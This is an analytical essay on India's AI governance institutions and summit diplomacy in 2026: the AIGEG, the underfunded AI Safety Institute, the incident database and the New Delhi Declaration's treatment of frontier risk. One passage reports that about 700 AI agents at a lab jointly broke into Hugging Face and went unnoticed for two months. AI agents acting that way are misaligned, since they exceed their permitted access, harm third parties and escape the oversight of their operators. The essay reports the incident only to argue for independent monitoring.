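Two weeks after the AIGEG's creation, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to any company offering AI tools in India. The officials also expected the group to steer most funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to consult on which jobs were at risk.

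This was already a departure from the Guidelines, which had advised against a separate AI law for the time being. The government has since moved toward legislation too. On 9 July Krishnan said it would start talks with interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP. In October Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

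It is hard to tell how much of this came from the AIGEG. Vaishnaw and Krishnan both sit on it, but they could have reached the same view inside their own ministry. No report of an AIGEG meeting seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and neither the jobs roadmap nor the list of uses to deploy, pilot or defer appears to be public. The group may be meeting in private, in which case companies and regulators outside MeitY have little information to act on.

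### What Sood said about a safety institute

The AISI is older than both bodies. In December 2024 a member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the government saw the planned institute as an adviser rather than a regulator. The reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described the IndiaAI Mission at length and mentioned a consultation on the institute's design, but did not answer the question.

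Vaishnaw announced the institute the following month. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it has a hub inside the IndiaAI Mission, and universities, research institutes and companies take on projects as its spokes. Its research is meant to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's languages and social conditions.

At the Carnegie Global Technology Summit in April 2025, Asianet Newsable asked Sood about plans for an AI safety institution. He replied that it "could even be virtual" and did not need a building, and emphasised "concentrated efforts on the safety aspect". He added that the government had already taken steps in its recent report on AI regulation, apparently the January 2025 draft of the Guidelines. He mentioned transparency, the techno-legal framework and data handling, and said "that is what you would do in an AI safety institute".

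A virtual institute is a reasonable way to begin, since the researchers already work at universities. But Sood's examples are mostly about how to build and govern AI systems. A safety institute also has to test what a finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank's network or deceive the people testing it. Those tests require a permanent team with secure computers and access to the model, and a written framework cannot replace them. Sood's later preface to the Guidelines comes closer to covering this work, giving the institute the tasks of "technical validation & safety research".

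Ravindran's committee set out a long list of functions. It wants the institute to:

- test AI systems and assess their risks
- draft standards, metrics and testing methods
- advise companies and regulators, and train officials
- forecast effects on privacy, labour and competition
- report to the coordinating group on how well industry is complying
- represent India in what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

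These functions give the institute no power to make a developer hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. Its compliance reports would therefore depend on what companies choose to tell it, and companies with problems to hide would have little reason to cooperate.

### Twenty crore rupees

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission's programme for safe and trusted AI. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the programme's budget as ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees, or a little over $2 million) over five years. This is about 0.2% of the mission's total budget of ₹10,372 crore. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies, and more than 220 times as much for computing capacity.

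The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, ten months before Vaishnaw announced the institute, so MeitY may have found money elsewhere since then. Based on the published figures, though, the institute has to share about ₹4 crore a year with the programme's research grants. That could pay for a small team and some university projects, but not for regular tests of the most advanced models.

The first eight projects predate the institute. They include work at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, a National Institute of Technology Raipur study of bias in healthcare systems, and ParakhAI, a toolkit from Civic Data Labs for auditing algorithms with public participation. The telecoms department's engineering centre is a partner in three of the eight. A second call for proposals covered watermarks, deepfake detection, risk assessment and stress tests. This research is useful, and some of it could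 become standards. But MeitY does not appear to have published the institute's staff numbers or the results of any tests it has run on a model.

Outsiders disagree about whether India has a working institute. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) treated it as established in September 2026. A week later, Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called India's governance architecture thoughtful but said it still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran sits on the TPEC and led the drafting of the Guidelines, which had given the institute a similar job ten months earlier.

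Access to models is another limit. Krishnan said in July that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software with an advanced AI model, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity testing* (2026). India had already begun checking critical systems with the models available to it, and Krishnan estimated that these could do 60–70% of the work. It is unclear whether the AISI has any part in this. Glasswing access would let India use a model to find holes in its software, but would not necessarily let the institute do its main job of testing whether the model itself is dangerous.

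### When a bank's AI system makes a mistake

Suppose a bank's fraud-detection model wrongly freezes a shopkeeper's account, and the shopkeeper cannot pay suppliers for two weeks. Several bodies could get involved, but only some have a working procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The bank, then the RBI's ombudsman if the bank does not resolve it | Operating |
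| Report of a cyberattack, if one caused the error | CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team | Operating |
| Report to the national AI incident database | The bank or the shopkeeper, voluntarily | Proposed |
| Technical test of the model | The AISI, if the bank agrees | Proposed, with no published example |
| Investigation and penalty | The RBI | Operating |
| Review of gaps in the law | The AIGEG, with advice from the TPEC | Both bodies exist, with no published review |

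The operating steps all predate the Guidelines, and none is specific to AI. They may be enough for the shopkeeper, who needs the account unfrozen and perhaps compensation. The RBI can investigate the bank and fine it if it broke the rules, whether a clerk or a model made the mistake.

The gap appears if the bank bought its model from a supplier that also sells to insurers and telecoms companies. The RBI would see only the banks' complaints, and other regulators would see the rest. Everyone might miss that the same flaw caused all of them.

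The incident database is meant to catch such patterns. The national system would query smaller databases run by regulators or other authorised bodies, all using the same format. Companies, regulators and individuals could file reports, with protection for confidential information. The committee's action plan schedules the groundwork for the short term and the launch for the medium term.

Two details of the design need work, starting with the definition of an incident. The body of the Guidelines uses the OECD's definition, which requires an AI system to have led to actual harm, while the glossary also covers malfunctions that could cause harm. If a bank employee notices the error and unfreezes the account before the shopkeeper tries to use it, the case counts as an incident only under the glossary's definition. The wider definition is better because near misses reveal faults before anyone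 gets hurt.

The other problem is trust, because sector regulators could run the local databases. A bank might then have to report its own failures to the RBI, which can fine it. The committee wants reporting to be penalty-free, but few banks would report without a written guarantee that the RBI's enforcement staff could not use the report against them.

In a June 2026 interview with Carnegie India, Ravindran still presented voluntary commitments and incident reporting as part of the answer while techno-legal tools mature (Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*). By September, the article with Joshi was calling for mandatory incident reports.

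### Coordination without powers

The argument for a body like the AIGEG starts with AI's effect on almost every sector. The RBI knows more about credit and the medical research council more about clinical trials than a new AI regulator would, at least at first. India also has too few technical experts to staff a new regulator without taking them from existing regulators. A coordinating group can share what one regulator learns with the others and spot gaps between them, and MeitY could create it by order, without waiting for parliament.

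This argument is weaker for the AIGEG than for the AIGG, because the AIGEG's members do not include the regulators whose work it is supposed to coordinate. Those regulators can send papers or attend by invitation, but a regulator that had no part in a decision has less reason to carry it out. The group also has no evident legal power to make an independent regulator do so.

The case for a body with its own powers is strongest for advanced general-purpose models, which do not belong to any one sector. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing, a field that would gain from mandatory tests. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, objected that India mostly uses other countries' models, so a blanket AI law could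 burden start-ups that did not build them. Mangalwedhe would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes systemic harm, but would make rules binding now for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance.

Both would accept binding rules for the bank in the example, where the RBI already has the power to act. They disagree about foreign developers, and events in the summer of 2026 favour Padmanabhuni. Ravindran and Joshi describe how about 700 AI agents at a leading lab worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. The lab needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. A duty to report incidents would not have helped in the meantime, because the lab could not report what it had not noticed. Early warning would have required independent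 monitoring, and India has no body that can demand it from a foreign lab.

A new Indian regulator would not automatically get that access either, since a foreign lab could refuse and stay out of the country. India's main leverage is the size of its market, and Ravindran suggested in the Carnegie interview that India could use it to negotiate access to advanced models. The government could, for example, let companies sell their most capable models in India only if the AISI or another independent tester had examined them first. The AIGEG could recommend such a condition, but the government would probably need a law to impose it on every developer.

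## What Sood and India have said around the global AI summits

Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The stated focus moved from safety at the first two to "action" in Paris and the spread of AI in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Before the New Delhi summit, ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank, expected safety to remain important under the new theme of impact (*Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*).

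### Paris and the roundtable with France

India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. On the first day, Sood's office, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, held an official side event at Sciences Po, a Paris university, with IISc and the IndiaAI Mission as partners. This was the second India-France AI Policy Roundtable, after a closed-door meeting at IISc in January, and Sood gave the opening remarks. The office's account, *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, sums up both meetings by theme and not by speaker, so its conclusions should be attributed to a mixed group of officials, academics and company staff, not to Sood personally.

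The office lists "key points" rather than formal recommendations. Participants wanted energy-efficient models, language models for the many languages of both countries, shared computing for researchers and start-ups, and better training for the workers who label data. The participants disagreed about "sovereign" models, which a country builds for itself. Some saw them as a natural step towards strategic autonomy, while others worried that they would split the field and make cooperation harder.

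The participants also discussed the techno-legal approach as a tool of diplomacy. They noted that countries have no structured way to arbitrate disputes over cross-border data, and thought techno-legal tools could protect national data while allowing cooperation. Software could record what each country contributed and on what terms, but it could not determine which country's law applied in a dispute.

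Safety came up mainly in connection with the planned AI Safety Institute and work with UNESCO. None of the key points concerns loss of control or dangerous capabilities in advanced models. The office described the January 2025 draft of the Guidelines as "led by the Principal Scientific Adviser", which supports the view that Sood's group, and not only MeitY, was behind it.

### Why access counts as a governance question

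On 29 December 2025 Sood's office completed *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper on computing power, data and models. Animesh Jain, an adjunct fellow at the office, had also organised the roundtables with France. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not the office's formal policy positions, but the office promoted the idea as its own in a social media post, calling AI infrastructure "a shared national resource" (IANS, *Govt releases white paper on democratising access to AI infrastructure*).

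According to the paper, India hosts nearly 20% of the world's data but has 3% of global data-centre capacity. It has less than 5% of the world's computing power suited to AI, while the United States and China together have over 70%.

Much of the paper is industrial policy. Access to computers and models is also a governance question because their owners decide who can use them, at what price and for what purpose. If a hospital's diagnostic tool runs on a foreign company's model, the company can change or withdraw it, and the Indian government may have little say. Access also affects who can check AI systems. A university checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Maithili needs processors, test questions in Maithili and access to the model. Jain points out that the Guidelines treat access to such resources as critical for reducing AI's risks.

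The government already runs a shared pool of more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which users can rent for less than ₹100 an hour, compared with more than ₹200 elsewhere. A start-up using 64 of them around the clock for 30 days (46,080 processor-hours) would pay at most about ₹4.6 million instead of more than ₹9.2 million. The saving could decide whether a small company trains a model at all, but the company would still need good data and experienced engineers.

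AIKosh, the government's national data platform, held 5,722 datasets in December 2025 and more than 7,400 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). These totals don't measure the datasets' quality. Jain stresses that sharing depends on good descriptions of the data and on institutions that can oversee it.

Jain proposes connecting these resources through an approach modelled on digital public infrastructure (DPI). The government would start with simple parts such as directories, registries and common access rules, and later add data sharing by consent and exchanges for spare computing power. Jain warns against presenting DPI as the answer to every problem and says a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks or shut out small institutions.

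Wider access also makes misuse easier, a risk that gets less attention in this argument. Jain asks for privacy safeguards, cybersecurity and clear accountability as more people use the shared resources. These would protect the data and the system, but cheap processors are as useful for building a fraud tool as for building a crop-disease detector. The operators of a public computing pool therefore also need rules about what users may train on it.

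### Sood's address to a Washington think tank

A month later, on 30 January 2026, Sood spoke on the same theme by video from New Delhi at a conference held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The conference was an official pre-summit event, according to CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Sood said that AI governance was no longer a niche policy area but "a core element of economic strategy, public trust, and sustainable development" (IANS's *India is pursuing trust-based AI governance vision*).

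He described an approach built on safety, accountability, transparency and inclusion, with enough flexibility to support innovation. He wanted the summit to widen access to computing, data and foundational models so they would not be concentrated "in a few geographies or companies". He also wanted developing countries to take an active part in global governance instead of just consuming AI.

IANS called this approach "trust-based", in contrast to rigid regulation. That could mean that the public trusts AI because someone has checked it, or that the government trusts companies to behave well without much checking. Sood's references to accountability and the techno-legal approach suggest the first meaning. But the Guidelines relied mostly on voluntary measures, so in practice India was still trusting companies a good deal.

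Sood also raised the energy demands of AI. Jayaraman (2026) reported in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on “People, Planet, and Progress”* that Sood, citing the International Energy Agency, said data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, nearly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and could use 945 by 2030. This complicates the push for access, since more users and data centres need more power. Jain expects data centres' share of India's electricity use to rise from about 0.5% to nearly 3% by 2030.

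Sood told the conference that the summit's success would depend on whether AI's capabilities turned into "widely shared public value". This aim is sensible but hard to use as a test of success, because reports of the speech include no measure of public value and no date for judging it.

### Sood in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its three themes, or *sutras*, were People, Planet and Progress. These are separate from the seven sutras of the Guidelines. Seven working groups, or *chakras*, prepared the outcomes, and one of them covered "Safe and Trusted AI". Prime Minister Narendra Modi called at the opening for AI to become a tool of inclusion, particularly for the Global South, according to PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

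Sood made his most direct statement on safety in an interview on the first day. He said "do no harm" must be the guiding principle, with innovation encouraged and "safety guardrails in place" (Gupta (2026), in *India Must Build Its Own AI Models*). He had named the same principle at the launch of the Guidelines. He gave the summit's third theme as "purpose" instead of "progress", and explained it as the question of whether AI makes life better or is "just an add-on".

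In the same interview he argued that India must build its own models, because its data differs from generic internet data and it "cannot remain just users". The case is strongest for languages and public services that foreign companies have little reason to serve well, and weaker for safety. An Indian model might make fewer mistakes about Indian law, but Indian companies and fraudsters could keep using foreign models, and the government would not learn what those models can do by owning a domestic one.

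Sood was more specific at a session on children. He said nobody yet knows the long-term effects of growing up with AI companions and personalised learning apps, called for more evidence, and warned that over-reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking (UNICEF's *Need for safe, inclusive and empowering AI framework for children* (2026)). He also pointed to his office's techno-legal white paper. UNICEF dates the session to 18 February, but Outlook Business' *AI a Double-Edged Sword, Need to Sharpen Edge of Opportunity* reports much the same remarks from a Monday, which would be the 16th.

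These remarks go slightly beyond the Guidelines' preference for evidence of actual harm, since proof of harm could come too late for children who are using AI companions now. Sood called for more research and a framework designed for children, though the release does not report him proposing a specific rule.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The declaration was released late on Saturday 21 February, a day after the summit ended. Officials first announced 88 endorsements by countries and international organisations (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). The list published with the text in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89: 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The differences probably reflect late additions.

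The United States and Britain endorsed the India summit's declaration after declining to sign the Paris one, which about 60 countries had endorsed. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed the India declaration. But China kept a lower profile than in Paris, with a smaller delegation and fewer announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

The declaration is not binding. The governments "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a library of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions. They set no deadlines, promise no money and do not have to report on progress. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, had argued for "accountable voluntary mechanisms". The declaration's projects are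 voluntary but lack that accountability.

Four outputs relate most directly to safety. Details of the last three come mainly from the Carnegie India interview with Ravindran, who co-chaired the safety working group with counterparts from Brazil and Japan.

| Output | Content | Backing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration's passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" | Recognises the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and suitable policy | All endorsers | No duties |
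| Trusted AI Commons | A shared collection of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice | Noted in the declaration | Too little money for development work |
| Guidance note on AI governance | Issues that a national AI policy should cover | 22 countries | Deliberately not prescriptive |
| Frontier AI commitments | Companies consider the Global South, track how people use AI and publish the results | Major AI companies, though two declined to sign | "Lightweight" guarantees, in Ravindran's word |

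Only about a quarter of the countries that endorsed the declaration have backed the guidance note, even though it is not binding. Ravindran said that almost none of those 22 countries would have supported a prescriptive version.

Voluntary summit texts matter more because few governments are imposing firm duties at home. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

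### The dispute over frontier risks

Critics said the summit had moved away from frontier risks, the dangers posed by the most capable models, such as large-scale cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", but added that safety still played a part. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that the week produced more in investment than in binding commitments. Others welcomed the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

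The loss of focus would matter because the summits are among the few occasions when the United States, China and most other large countries discuss AI together. India cannot force foreign labs to accept inspections, so it depends on what the governments and companies with the most advanced models agree to share. On this argument, India had a particular interest in keeping frontier risks on the agenda.

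Ravindran rejected the criticism in the June 2026 interview with him and Singh. He argued that people in the Global South stand to gain basic healthcare, education and better public services from AI, and that guardrails should develop as these uses spread. He said it would have been wrong to open the discussion with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". He also defines safety broadly, to include job losses and whether people can see that a system is safe.

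He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That figure cannot settle the dispute, because it counts access and safety together and the critics say that access displaced safety. Carnegie India's written summary replaces "access" with "trust", which makes his claim stronger than it was.

The text of the declaration supports the critics' view. The working group had "Safe" in its name, but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text. The closest it comes to these subjects is a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. Even the frontier AI commitments, as Ravindran described them, are about measuring how people use AI. Such data would help a government learn which jobs are changing, but it would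 not show whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid.

Ravindran's argument is stronger on everyday safety. A medical chatbot that works in English but fails in Bhojpuri can hurt people now, and few existing benchmarks would detect the failure. The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tests for such cases, which is safety work that earlier summits had largely neglected. But the governments did not give it enough money to develop new tests, so for now it can only gather existing ones.

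His point about existential risk depends on the risk being very small. He gave no source for 0.0001%, which was probably a figure of speech. If the true risk were 1%, a country of 1.4 billion people would have strong reason to put it on the agenda, whatever else it needed from AI.

Development and attention to frontier risk also conflict less than this framing suggests. By June, Ravindran accepted that AI systems able to find and exploit software flaws on their own had taken people by surprise. He called this alarming "if we are complacent" and wanted India to move quickly to repair its own software with the same tools. Attackers could aim such systems at the banks, hospitals and government services through which India hopes to deliver the benefits of AI. A declaration about those benefits could have included a sentence on that risk without changing its theme.

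He also thought that India should try to join the two countries with the most capable models, if at all possible. This differs from the summit's goal of spreading access, which would make the technology less concentrated, because it would add one more country to a small group. India could pursue both goals, but it would have less reason to press for openness once it had joined that group.

Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. Ravindran hoped it would keep the focus on the Global South and bring more concrete outcomes and more resources.

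### Geneva and Kyoto

India sent Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Singh called the UN the right place to build consensus and said that poorer countries could not take part meaningfully until others helped close "glaring capacity gaps", according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). This continued the argument about access that Sood made in January.

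Singh also named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as principles for AI governance, and said the New Delhi summit had reflected them. The official description of the summit's People theme mentions safeguarding rights, but the declaration includes none of the three principles. India's statement in Geneva was therefore firmer on safety than the declaration it had persuaded many countries to endorse five months earlier.

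In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a plan to use "super intelligence" to speed up research. India was not among the endorsers (Prokerala's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)), although Indonesia, Chile and Argentina were, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The reports give no reason for India's absence, and India had promoted its own network for AI in science in February, so little can be concluded from it. The Kyoto statement is also about research and funding, so India's absence is weak evidence of its position on the dangers of superintelligence.

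Sood's own position on those dangers is hard to establish. The reports of his CSIS address, his summit interview and the session on children do not mention superintelligence or loss of control, and neither does his preface to the Guidelines. He spoke of safety on all three occasions, but the specific concerns he raised were energy use, the concentration of resources and the effects on children.
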